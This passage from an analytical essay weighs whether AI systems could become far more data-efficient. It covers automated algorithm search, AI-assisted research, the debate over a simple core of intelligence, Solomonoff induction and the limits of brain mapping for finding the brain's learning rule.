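Byrnes also gives a reason to expect the same with learning algorithms. Automatic design works best for programs that take little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write. Image classifiers are a good example, because a computer can run one thousands of times a second and it needs a great many details about the shapes of trucks and trees. Byrnes thinks learning algorithms are poorly suited to automatic design, because testing one can occupy a supercomputer for weeks and the principles behind it are simple enough for people to write down.

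He therefore expected meta-learning to remain a way of adjusting settings inside algorithms that people had designed. He acknowledged there might be exceptions, but knew of none that had led to state-of-the-art results.

DiscoRL is now such an exception, at least in games. Its search determined far more than a few settings, and researchers only partly understand the rule it found. But Byrnes's objection still has some force, because people supplied the overall design and backpropagation made the changes in both loops, while evolution had no such help. Developing DiscoRL was more like engineers leaving the hardest component to a computer than like evolving a brain from nothing.

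His point about computing power is harder to answer. If each candidate algorithm has to learn for a human lifetime before anyone can judge it, each test would take 10²⁴ operations, using the central estimate for a brain. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, could run about 47,000 such tests a year at full speed. A single run of the search for Lion had roughly two-thirds that many candidates, so a search of that size would take Colossus 2 about eight months. Evolution had the lives of quadrillions of animals, though most of them had much smaller brains.

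Shorter tests take less computation, but they favour learning rules that bring quick gains. DiscoRL evaluates changes to its rule over a limited series of updates, and Goldie and colleagues warn that cutting such calculations short biases the result. In a short test, a way of storing memories that helps a learner only years later would look like wasted effort. Such a test can easily miss one of the brain's best-supported advantages, which is keeping old knowledge while learning new things.

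### AI systems as algorithm researchers

An automatic search can be informed rather than blind, because AI systems increasingly read, form hypotheses and choose experiments, as human researchers do. If AI systems become good enough at this, the distinction between hand-designed and automatically discovered algorithms will largely disappear.

AI is probably already speeding up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, in METR's main analysis, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks an estimated 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies'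 models reduced the figure to 1.4.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't examine the case in detail because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

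This counts somewhat against Byrnes's expectation that language models will help researchers only as much as earlier tools such as search engines did. But progress can speed up without a new learning algorithm, through better data, better tuning or more efficient code. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. Those using the newer model, Claude Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. However, a fine-tuning program can run faster without the model learning any more from each example.

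AI systems can invent algorithms. In October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-discovered method for multiplying two very large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 operations. Decades of earlier work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's follow-up, an AI-generated proof that no method can have a lower exponent, with the exponent formalised in the proof checker Lean.

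AI also discovered an efficient method for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest diet that supplies enough of every nutrient. The number of arithmetic steps the method takes doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), Sophie Huiberts counts finding such a method as one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

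These discoveries are good evidence that AI can do more than rearrange what people already know, but AI systems do much worse at ordinary research. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the most important findings.

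Reusing ideas can still achieve a lot. Mandal's team mostly combined familiar techniques, such as averaging several networks, and made training on a fixed supply of text about 13 times as data-efficient. AI systems that can try thousands of such combinations might find more gains without discovering a new principle.

### Why a theorem is easier to check

AI's record may be better in mathematics partly because answers there are much easier to check. A proof checker such as Lean can confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. Mathematicians can also prove that a method for multiplying matrices works for every matrix, and count the operations it needs. An AI system can therefore make many attempts and keep only those that pass such checks.

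To find out which of two algorithms learns language, driving or a trade from less experience, researchers have to train both. No proof can settle the question, because the answer depends on regularities in the world that nobody has written down as axioms. Researchers have to choose some tasks, decide how much data and computation to allow, and give both algorithms the same prior. A different choice of tasks might reverse the result.

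The results also vary by chance. In Sygkounas's experiment, one discovered rule scored 260.6 at landing a simulated spacecraft, while the best standard algorithm scored 250.1. Each figure is an average of only five training runs, and the discovered rule's score typically varied by about 19 points between runs, so its lead may be due to chance. If a new rule really were 5% better but scores varied by 20%, researchers would need about 250 runs of each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. That many runs is feasible for a small game but not for a leading language model.

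A real improvement may depend on what researchers compare it with. Diffusion language models lost their advantage on repeated text once Xu's team tuned the ordinary models better. An improvement may also fail to scale up, as several biologically inspired learning rules did on ImageNet. An AI system that relies on small experiments could produce many improvements that disappear against a stronger baseline or at a larger scale.

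Contests with a fixed supply of data, such as Q Labs's, directly reward learning more from less data. They also make part of the problem easier to check, because an AI system can find out within hours or days whether an idea helped. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks of this kind, so AI may soon become very good at these contests. But a method that wins with 100 million tokens of text might not be any better at learning to drive or to do a job, and the only known way to find out is to train a system with it.

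## Are there a few general principles to find?

There may be no general principles of learning for people or automatic searches to discover. The brain may instead owe its efficiency to thousands of separate adaptations, each useful for one kind of problem. Researchers could still copy those one at a time, but lsusr's prediction that a handful of papers could set out the brain's core algorithm would then be wrong.

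Everyone agrees that an adult mind is complicated. The dispute is about the learning procedure that produces one, which could be much simpler.

### One brain design, many uses

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues for a "simple(ish) core", starting with the cortex. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells, and Byrnes thinks it starts as a more or less uniform learning algorithm with random connections. The design also has to fit in a small genome, and evolution has had little time to change it since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people invented farming, science, computers and rockets without any change to this design. None of these has much to do with survival on the African savannah, so Byrnes concludes that the brain must contain something general.

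The inventions are the best part of this argument, because evolution can't have prepared people for rocketry. But they tell us less about how well a single brain learns than the list suggests, because whole societies produced them. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed, and every later invention built on earlier ones.

Chimpanzees also complicate the argument, because they have the same general kind of cortex as humans but do no science. If the cortical algorithm explains human intelligence, chimpanzees probably have most of it, and what sets humans apart must come from a larger brain or from additions such as language. A compact principle could therefore exist but not be enough on its own to produce human intelligence.

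Cannell draws on evidence from neuroscience to argue that the brain is a universal learning machine. Evolution, in this view, supplies the learning machinery, the rewards, a rough layout and a small set of simple circuits, and the brain learns everything else. If so, a patch of cortex should be able to learn a new function when it receives new input.

Experiments partly confirm this. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, describes how Mriganka Sur's team rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That area developed a map of visual orientations similar to the one in the normal visual cortex, but messier. The ferrets also learned to respond differently to lights from different directions. Cannell adds that some blind people find their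 way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, which they process largely in areas that sighted people use for vision.

Nielsen warns that the ferret tests covered only very crude aspects of sight. Another difficulty for Cannell's view is that the same areas do the same jobs in almost everyone. Cannell's explanation is that location determines function, so an area becomes visual because signals from the eyes arrive there. That is plausible for the main sensory areas, but it is a less convincing explanation of why people born with a specific disability, such as an inability to recognise faces, often never fully overcome it. A completely general learner should be able to use some other area instead.

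### How long is the recipe?

Nielsen estimates how much information separates a human brain from a chimpanzee's. The two genomes differ at about 125 million bases, which at 2 bits each makes 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this affects the brain, so Nielsen assumes half. English text carries about 1 bit per letter, which gives

125 million bits ≈ 125 million letters ≈ 25 million words

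That is about 30 times the length of the King James Bible. One person could hardly master it, but Nielsen thinks a group of specialists might, and concludes that people should one day be able to understand the brain's basic principles.

However, 25 million words is a high upper limit, 500 times the combined length of five 10,000-word scientific papers. The same 125 million bits could hold a short general algorithm with many minor adjustments, or a thousand unrelated mechanisms of 125,000 bits each. So we can't tell from the size of the genome whether the brain has one principle or a thousand.

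The estimate also assumes that the important principles are in the part of the genome we don't share with chimpanzees. Nielsen admits this is a guess. Zador sees no sign of a basic principle in human brains that mouse brains lack, so he would look in the shared part, which is much larger.

### The case for many parts

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought the search for a general principle was a mistake. "The trick is that there is no trick", he wrote, arguing that intelligence comes from many different processes. He pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures. Evolutionary psychologists add that people in every culture share many complex behaviours, such as music, dance and the use of pronouns, which suggests that the brain evolved some specialised machinery.

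Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, took a similar view in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), calling intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". On this account, the brain's parts are specialised for jobs inside the mind as well as for tasks in the world. Similarly, an animal needs its heart for hunting and everything else it does, though the heart's own job is to pump blood. If intelligence works like this, recovering only one of its parts may yield nothing useful.

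Yudkowsky also explains why complicated machinery should be nearly the same in everyone. Suppose an eye needs five genes, and each is present in only a fifth of the population. The chance of inheriting all five is

(1/5)⁵ = 1/3,125

so a gene that helps only when the other four are present would rarely be useful. Evolution has to build such systems gradually, with each new part spreading after the parts it depends on have become common. This process has no particular tendency to produce a simple design. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, whom Yudkowsky quotes, concluded that the study of organisms is closer to reverse engineering than to physics.

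Nielsen replies that a common principle can still explain different parts. Planets, comets and tides once seemed unrelated, and Newton explained them all with gravity. The analogy shows that variety doesn't rule out a simple explanation, but it doesn't show that the brain has one. Unlike planets, comets and tides, the brain's parts were shaped by natural selection to do different jobs, so they may not share a common principle.

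Yudkowsky blamed AI's early failures on "physics envy", the search for one process that would explain all of intelligence. Progress since 2002 counts against that diagnosis. Engineers used a short training procedure to make language models, without building in separate modules for grammar, programming and geometry, and the models got most of their complexity from data.

But that success doesn't settle how brains work or what current AI lacks. The brain's two best-supported advantages are its pairing of fast and slow memory and its specialised rewards, and these are separate mechanisms, neither of which follows from the other. Byrnes's account of the brain also combines a fairly uniform learning part with a steering part full of specialised circuits. His view is therefore closer to Yudkowsky's than the choice between one principle and many suggests, and they differ mainly over how much of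 the brain's learning ability comes from the uniform part.

Nielsen doesn't expect anyone to write an intelligent program in under a thousand lines, but he recommends working as though it were possible, because optimists try more things. He also approves of the mathematician Jack Schwartz's remark in the 1980s that some of the hoped-for developments in AI might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

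### Who can claim the bitter lesson?

Even if brains do follow a few principles, AI's history gives some reason to doubt that copying them is the best strategy. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that general methods that make use of computation have beaten all others by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers who build their own knowledge into a system may gain an advantage for a few years, but then computers become fast enough for a simpler method to do better. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

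Sutton's lesson may still leave room for reverse-engineering the brain's learning algorithm. He calls the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and says researchers should build in only "meta-methods" that can discover those contents for themselves. A learning algorithm is such a method, so Byrnes and Cannell could argue that a uniform cortex, which starts with little knowledge of the world, is an example of Sutton's lesson. But companies that build language models can argue that they already have a general method and need only give it more computation.

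Sutton is not sure that language models are an example of the bitter lesson. In September 2025 he told Patel that they use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, quotes this remark and argues that the models may succeed because of the scale of their human data, not just their computation. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares today's spending on expert-written examples to the expert systems of earlier decades, when companies paid specialists to help turn their reasoning into code.

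Anna Rogers also distinguishes two readings of the lesson. The soft reading is that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation, and the hard reading is that scale is all anyone needs. Only the hard reading makes new principles unnecessary, and it goes beyond what the history shows, since people had to invent the general methods before anyone could scale them up.

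The lesson is also a poor guide to the data gap, because it is about what happens when computation becomes cheap. Rogers points out that in a game like chess, a program can generate unlimited information by playing against itself. A language model can't generate true facts about the world this way, and cheaper chips don't supply more driving or office experience. A method can therefore use computation very well and still learn too little from each example.

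Researchers reverse-engineering the brain should copy how it learns and leave out what it knows. Built-in knowledge can help a lot, as EMPA's assumptions about objects did, but only in a world that matches it.

### A general principle that nobody can run

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a compact theoretical principle for learning from very little data. The learner considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far, and gives each program of length k bits a weight of 2^(−k). Shorter programs therefore get much more weight, so a 20-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. The learner then predicts the next observation by taking a weighted vote among these programs.

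This method makes surprisingly few mistakes. Suppose the world follows a fixed rule, with no randomness, and a program of k bits can express it. In a refinement that Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin introduced in the 1970s, no program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight of all programs at or below 1. Whenever the vote is wrong, programs with at least half of the remaining weight must have failed to predict what happened, and the learner discards them. After m mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most 2^(−m). The correct program is never discarded, so its weight must still fit within that total:

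2^(−k) ≤ 2^(−m), and therefore m ≤ k

If the rule takes 1,000 bits to write down, the learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes, even over a trillion predictions.

But the length of a program depends on the programming language, so the language acts as a prior. Changing languages lengthens a program by at most the length of a translator between them. A translator of 10,000 bits could cause up to 10,000 extra mistakes. That hardly matters to a learner with a trillion observations, but it could ruin one with only a few hundred.

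The bigger problem is that no computer can carry out the full method. Some programs run for ever without producing their next output, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all such programs. A time limit on each program avoids this problem, but there are still far too many programs to check. Even 100 bits, only enough for a dozen or so characters of text, can form about 1.3 × 10³⁰ different strings. Colossus 2 would need about 27 years to go through them at one operation each, and every extra bit would double the time.

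So learning from little data has a simple solution if computation is unlimited. Any missing principles must concern how to learn well with limited computation, and above all which explanations to try first. The dispute about the brain applies here too, because good shortcuts could be general or could be many separate tricks.

Case and Danger tested a small-scale method of this kind in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026). Their program, AlexNot, uses no neural networks. It searches for short programs that explain the examples in ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation tasks, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each, at a cost of $0.000035. That is a low score, but it took very little computation. The search needed guidance from pattern-matchers based on "core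 knowledge", so even this simple approach depends on useful assumptions about the puzzles.

Neural networks may already use rough versions of Solomonoff's ideas. Weight decay discourages needlessly complicated solutions, and averaging several networks takes more than one hypothesis into account. Both reduce the data needed for learning, but neither comes close to Solomonoff's ideal learner. Although nobody can run that learner, there may be usable methods that come closer to it than today's do.

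### Would somebody have found it already?

Companies have spent billions of dollars on AI, and a much better learning algorithm would be extremely valuable. The fact that nobody has found one is some evidence that it doesn't exist or is very hard to find. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with a huge potential for profit, but he gives a few examples of ideas that people could have had years earlier, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Another of his examples is the study of cause and effect, which in his view remained confused for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

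His best-known comparison, made in 2025, was with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It was unsolved then, and he thought it might still have an elegant proof.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude and written in the language of the proof checker Lean. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that the proof was about 17 million lines long and confirmed it with two independently written checkers. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, cut it to about 76,000 lines.

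In one way the proof strengthens Byrnes's comparison. In 2025 the hypothesis could still have been false, in which case the long failure to prove it would not have been evidence about overlooked discoveries. We now know that there was a proof to find. The proof also shows that a long period without success can end suddenly. According to Yudkowsky, quoted in Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), forecasters had expected a solution in 2035 just a week before the proof.

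But the proof doesn't show that people had missed something simple. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the original would fill about 60,000 pages. An online guide, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), summarises the structure in three sentences, as one hard estimate and two well-understood steps that turn it into the result. All the difficulty is in the estimate, which relies on advanced tools that mathematicians developed long after 1859. Much of the delay may have been because those tools didn't exist yet.

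Shorter accounts for human readers are still incomplete. Rubinstein's 265-page working draft depends on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation but omits one of the arithmetic bounds it needs. The argument became more than 200 times shorter in five days, so an elegant version may yet appear, but Byrnes can't yet use the argument as an example of an elegant one.

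The comparison is also weak, regardless of the proof, because a nearly complete proof wins no prize, whereas a company can profit from a learning algorithm only slightly better than its competitors'. If a much better approach existed, we might expect an early, imperfect version to have attracted attention by now. Byrnes expects the new approach to look unimportant until superintelligence is perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work away. But he bases this mainly on his belief in a simple core, so it isn't independent evidence for one.

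In *My AGI safety research: 2026 review, '27 plans*, published on 4 December, after the proof, Byrnes still attributes human intelligence to a fairly uniform learning algorithm that is more powerful than language models. The proof makes it more likely that AI would help find such an algorithm. It also makes past failures to find one less informative, because earlier researchers had no comparable help. If systems this capable search for several years and find nothing, that will be much better evidence against a simple core.

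The blogger Scott Alexander estimates the wait from past breakthroughs alone. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. If an approach has been dominant for a years, the rule gives it a chance of a/(a + t) of lasting another t years. Transformers are nine years old, so

9/(9 + 3) = 75%

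which leaves a 25% chance that something equally important will appear within three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which Alexander dates to sixteen years ago, the same chance takes about five years. The rule ignores everything except elapsed time, so these are very rough figures. They do show that nine years without a successor is weak evidence that none is coming soon.

### What rival architectures show

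Researchers have found several alternatives to the transformer that work about as well. Mamba, a design from 2023, keeps a running summary of a text instead of looking back at every earlier token. With up to a few billion parameters, it predicts text about as accurately as a transformer. In vision, modern versions of the older convolutional networks can match transformers. But architecture sometimes matters. Byrnes cites a 2020 example in which LSTMs, an older type of language network, followed a different scaling curve from transformers.

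The similar results suggest that the transformer's layout doesn't explain its success, and that changing the layout alone is unlikely to make AI a thousand times more data-efficient. They are mildly encouraging for reverse-engineering, since the exact wiring of the cortex may not matter much either.

But these rival architectures all learn in similar ways. Engineers train them with backpropagation, usually on the same goals and data, and stop training before people use them. Their similar performance is therefore weak evidence about what would happen with a different learning rule, richer rewards or a memory that keeps changing. Researchers have searched thoroughly among architectures that suit backpropagation, but much less elsewhere.

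That is starting to change. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article from the news site Transformer, describes heavily funded work on learned models of the world, pure reinforcement learning, and combinations of neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. If these projects also perform about as well as transformers trained on the same amount of data, it will be much harder to argue that researchers have overlooked a better principle.

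## What would reverse-engineering a learning agent require?

Anyone who wants to copy the brain's way of learning first has to decide how closely to copy the brain. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that a full explanation of any system that processes information covers three levels:

- the goal, meaning what the system computes and why that is useful
- the algorithm, meaning the steps it follows
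- the physical mechanism that carries out those steps.

In the car-journey program, the goal is an accurate estimate of the travel time, the algorithm is the one-line correction, and the mechanism is a computer chip. A person with pencil and paper could apply the same correction, so someone copying the algorithm could ignore the chip. Reverse-engineering how the brain learns means finding its equivalent of that correction. Researchers also need to know part of the goal, since the goal determines what counts as a mistake.

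However, most of the algorithms a brain follows are skills it has learned, not the procedure it learns with. Marblestone told Patel that neuroscientists should therefore describe the brain as engineers describe an artificial network, by its architecture, learning rule, starting state and training goals. On this view, they don't need to work out how someone's neurons represent the Golden Gate Bridge, which is probably an extremely complicated learned pattern.

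### How much detail can researchers ignore?

About thirty neurons control the rhythm of a lobster's stomach. Researchers have known for decades how these neurons connect, but still can't fully explain how they work together. Byrnes uses this example in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, though he took it from a book without checking its references. The mechanism is very complicated, but it produces a steady rhythm that a programmer can reproduce in one line of code.

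Byrnes argues that the same holds for anything useful the brain does. Even if the mechanism is strange, its useful effect must be simple enough for people to understand and program. He expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to find than those of a microscopic worm's nervous system, because people know which human abilities they want to copy, such as conversation and invention. With the worm, any quirk of its nervous system could be an accident or could help in a situation that arises once every five generations, and nobody could tell which.

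But an engineer can replace the lobster's thirty neurons with one line only because we already know their job is to keep a rhythm. We don't know as clearly what the cortex does when it learns, so we can't tell whether the exact timing of spikes, or a chemical that spreads between neurons, is a biological accident or the reason people need so little data. In *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence*, Zador, Richards and colleagues (2022) say that deciding which details to ignore is part of the greatest challenge in applying neuroscience to AI.

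In principle, researchers could find out which details of the brain are needed for fast learning by removing them one at a time from a model of the brain and checking whether it still learns as quickly. But they would first need a model that learns as quickly as an animal.

Byrnes is also much less confident about the hypothalamus and brainstem than about the cortex. An instinct might help in 500 situations that our ancestors often met, do harm in another 499, and have no simple explanation for why it exists. His argument is therefore more convincing if the brain's advantage comes from a uniform cortex than if it comes from specialised rewards.

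### What neuroscientists have mapped

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a nervous system and every synapse between them. To make one, researchers usually preserve a dead animal's brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step known as proofreading.

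Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe how far neuroscientists have got with mapping brains and with recording them in action:

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | All, in about ten datasets | About half |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain |
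| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | All, in a male and a female brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About a million |
| Human | About 100 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Tiny local samples |

The cost per neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would still cost $7 billion.

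A more detailed estimate is similar or higher, at $8 billion to $22 billion. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) adapts a projection by the charity Wellcome for mapping one mouse brain with electron microscopes. Taking the pictures would cost $300 million, aligning them and tracing the cells $800 million, and proofreading $7 billion to $21 billion.

Payne's organisation, the non-profit E11 Bio, hopes to eliminate the need for most proofreading. Its method, PRISM, makes each neuron produce a random combination of proteins that serves as a barcode. If two fragments have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same cell, even where the software could not trace a path between them. Eighteen proteins, each present or absent, give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations. Giving every neuron in a mouse its own barcode would take at least 27 proteins, but fewer could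 still help tell neighbouring cells apart.

In December 2024, Payne predicted that the cost could fall a hundredfold within five years. A mouse brain would then cost roughly $80 million to $220 million, and later ones might cost as little as $10 million each. Even at $10 million per mouse brain, a human brain, which is about a thousand times larger, would cost $10 billion.

These projections assume a large increase in scale. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* describes a related method, LICONN, which researchers have used on pieces of tissue up to about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre in volume. A mouse brain is about 500,000 times larger.

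Better software may also reduce the cost. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest AI methods make proofreading cost about as much as taking the pictures, at least for pieces of around a cubic millimetre. If that held for a whole mouse brain, Payne's total would drop to about $1.4 billion. But *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading* (Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues, July 2026) still described proofreading as the dominant cost.

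Light microscopes can also show which molecules are present at each synapse, whereas electron microscopes reveal little about this. The molecules help to determine what type of cell a neuron is and how strongly it affects its neighbours. Two circuits with identical wiring can behave differently if their synapses contain different molecules.

### Why a map does not reveal the learning rule

A wiring map, or connectome, can reveal what a circuit does. In *Connectomes*, Kyllmann and Keesey (2026) describe a type of neuron in the fly's visual system, Dm3, whose branches seemed randomly scattered. The connectome showed three subtypes, each aligned with a different axis of the fly's eye. Researchers predicted from the wiring alone that these neurons belonged to a circuit for seeing shapes, and later recordings from living flies confirmed the prediction.

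Finding out how an animal learns is harder, because a map shows a brain at one moment. For example, the car-journey program estimated 6 minutes for its first journey, which was 4 kilometres long with 2 traffic lights. The estimate was too low, so the program's rule raised the parameters from 1 and 1 to 1.4 and 1.2.

Now suppose the program had followed a rule like the one Donald Hebb proposed in 1949, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. This version ignores the error and multiplies the program's output by each input and by 1/60:

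distance: 1 + 6 × 4 / 60 = 1.4

traffic lights: 1 + 6 × 2 / 60 = 1.2

The results are identical. Someone with perfect measurements of both parameters before and after the journey couldn't tell which rule the program had used.

To tell the rules apart, an experimenter would need a journey that the program estimates correctly. Suppose the next journey is 5 kilometres with 5 lights, and the program correctly estimates 13 minutes. The first rule changes nothing, whereas Hebb's rule raises the distance parameter by 13 × 5 / 60, or about 1.1. So researchers have to choose experiences for which rival rules predict different changes, and record the inputs, outputs and any error signals as well as the changes in the connections.

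A connectome provides none of this. Researchers can't map the same brain before and after a lesson, because mapping destroys it. They can compare trained animals with untrained ones, but individual brains differ regardless of training. Even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses.

Marblestone thinks a connectome would be valuable because it would put a huge number of constraints on existing theories, though he accepts that it won't reveal the learning rule by itself. For example, it would show how many kinds of teaching signal reach each part of the cortex, and whether visual and auditory areas connect to the rest of the brain in the same way. Establishing these basic facts one experiment at a time would take far longer.

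### Watching synapses change

Researchers have begun to record synapses while animals learn. In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning* (2025), Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama repeatedly imaged individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. Synapses on a neuron's upper branches tended to strengthen if they were active at the same time as nearby synapses, while those on its lower branches tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired. When the researchers stopped the neurons from firing, strengthening decreased on the lower branches but not on the upper ones.

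This is the kind of evidence that reverse-engineering needs, and it rules out the idea that every synapse in a neuron follows the same simple rule. But it comes from a small number of synapses in one brain area during one kind of learning. It doesn't show what problem the two rules solve together, or whether they help the mouse learn from less experience.

There may also be an easier approach. *Identifying Learning Rules from Neural Network Observables* (Nayebi, Srivastava et al., 2020) trained many artificial networks with several learning rules, then tried to identify each network's rule from the kinds of measurement a neuroscientist might make. Summary statistics of either the connections or the neurons' activity worked, but activity was more reliable when measurements were noisy or covered few neurons. The results suggest that recording several hundred neurons at intervals throughout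 learning could be enough to identify the rule.

Neuroscientists can already record that many neurons, so a full connectome may not be necessary. This method's main limitation is that it can only be used to choose among rules people have already thought of. If the brain uses an unknown principle, a good match with one of those rules could be misleading.

Existing recordings have other limitations. Those with the widest coverage measure calcium, which changes too slowly to show every spike, and they usually take between 1 and 30 images a second. Zanichelli and colleagues found that recordings last at most about a hundredth of an animal's life. Researchers also usually hold the animal's head still, which restricts what the animal can learn to do.

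### What happened to MICrONS

The US government has paid for one large attempt to improve AI by mapping a brain. In 2016, IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), a $100 million effort according to The New York Times (2025). The program's head, Jacob Vogelstein, said in Quanta Magazine's *Mapping the Brain to Build Better Machines* that he wanted to "revolutionize machine learning by reverse engineering the algorithms and computations of the brain".

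Three teams set out to study how the visual cortex works and write algorithms based on what they learned. All three started from the theory that the brain predicts what it will see and compares the prediction with what it actually sees. One team thought the brain ran something like a physics simulation, another that it assembled scenes from a library of parts, and the third that it learned statistical expectations. IARPA planned to test whether each team's algorithm could use one example of an unfamiliar object to find others among thousands of unlabelled pictures.

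*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes a successful effort to map part of a mouse's brain. Researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons over a week while the mouse watched clips from films, sports videos and computer-generated scenes. They then cut the same piece of brain into nearly 28,000 slices and photographed them with five electron microscopes, which took about six months. The resulting map contains more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. The teams' software also helped other researchers map the fly's brain.

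The main scientific findings concern cell types and wiring patterns. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect, both within and between visual areas. Researchers already knew this about neurons within one area, and MICrONS showed that it was much more general. The same researchers trained artificial networks with feedback connections on a simple classification task, and these developed a similar pattern, so the pattern can't show that the brain has a learning rule that AI lacks.

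Much less has reached AI. In *Learning from Brains How to Regularize Machines* (2019), Li, Brendel and colleagues, including members of one MICrONS team, trained an image classifier to represent pictures somewhat as a mouse's visual cortex does. The classifier became better at handling noisy or deliberately altered images. But the researchers copied the mouse's representations, not its way of learning, and they still trained the classifier by backpropagation.

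Ideas have mostly travelled from AI to neuroscience. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes an artificial network that learned to predict how neurons in the mouse's visual cortex respond to videos. Neuroscientists can use it to simulate experiments that would take too long in an animal.

MICrONS is a reason not to promise that a wiring map will transform machine learning. But it wasn't a fair test of whether neuroscience can reveal a learning algorithm, because the mouse watched videos and didn't have to learn a task. The data cover the responses and connections of a visual system that was already trained, so researchers have to infer the learning rule from the result of learning.

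### Could the usual methods recognise an algorithm?

More data may not help if researchers can't interpret it. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying standard neuroscience methods to a chip that people already understand, the MOS 6502 from the 1970s. They simulated its roughly 3,500 transistors running three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*. They had the chip's complete wiring diagram and could record every transistor at every moment.

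In one experiment, they disabled one transistor at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of damage to a small part of the brain. Some transistors were essential to one game but not the others. Each of these carries out a small general operation, such as part of an addition, that one game happens to need and the others don't, so it would be misleading to call them "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

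Other methods gave similarly misleading results. The activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the screen, although they didn't directly control it. The analyses found real patterns but didn't reveal how the chip processes information, which an engineer can explain with a diagram of its memory, arithmetic unit and instructions.

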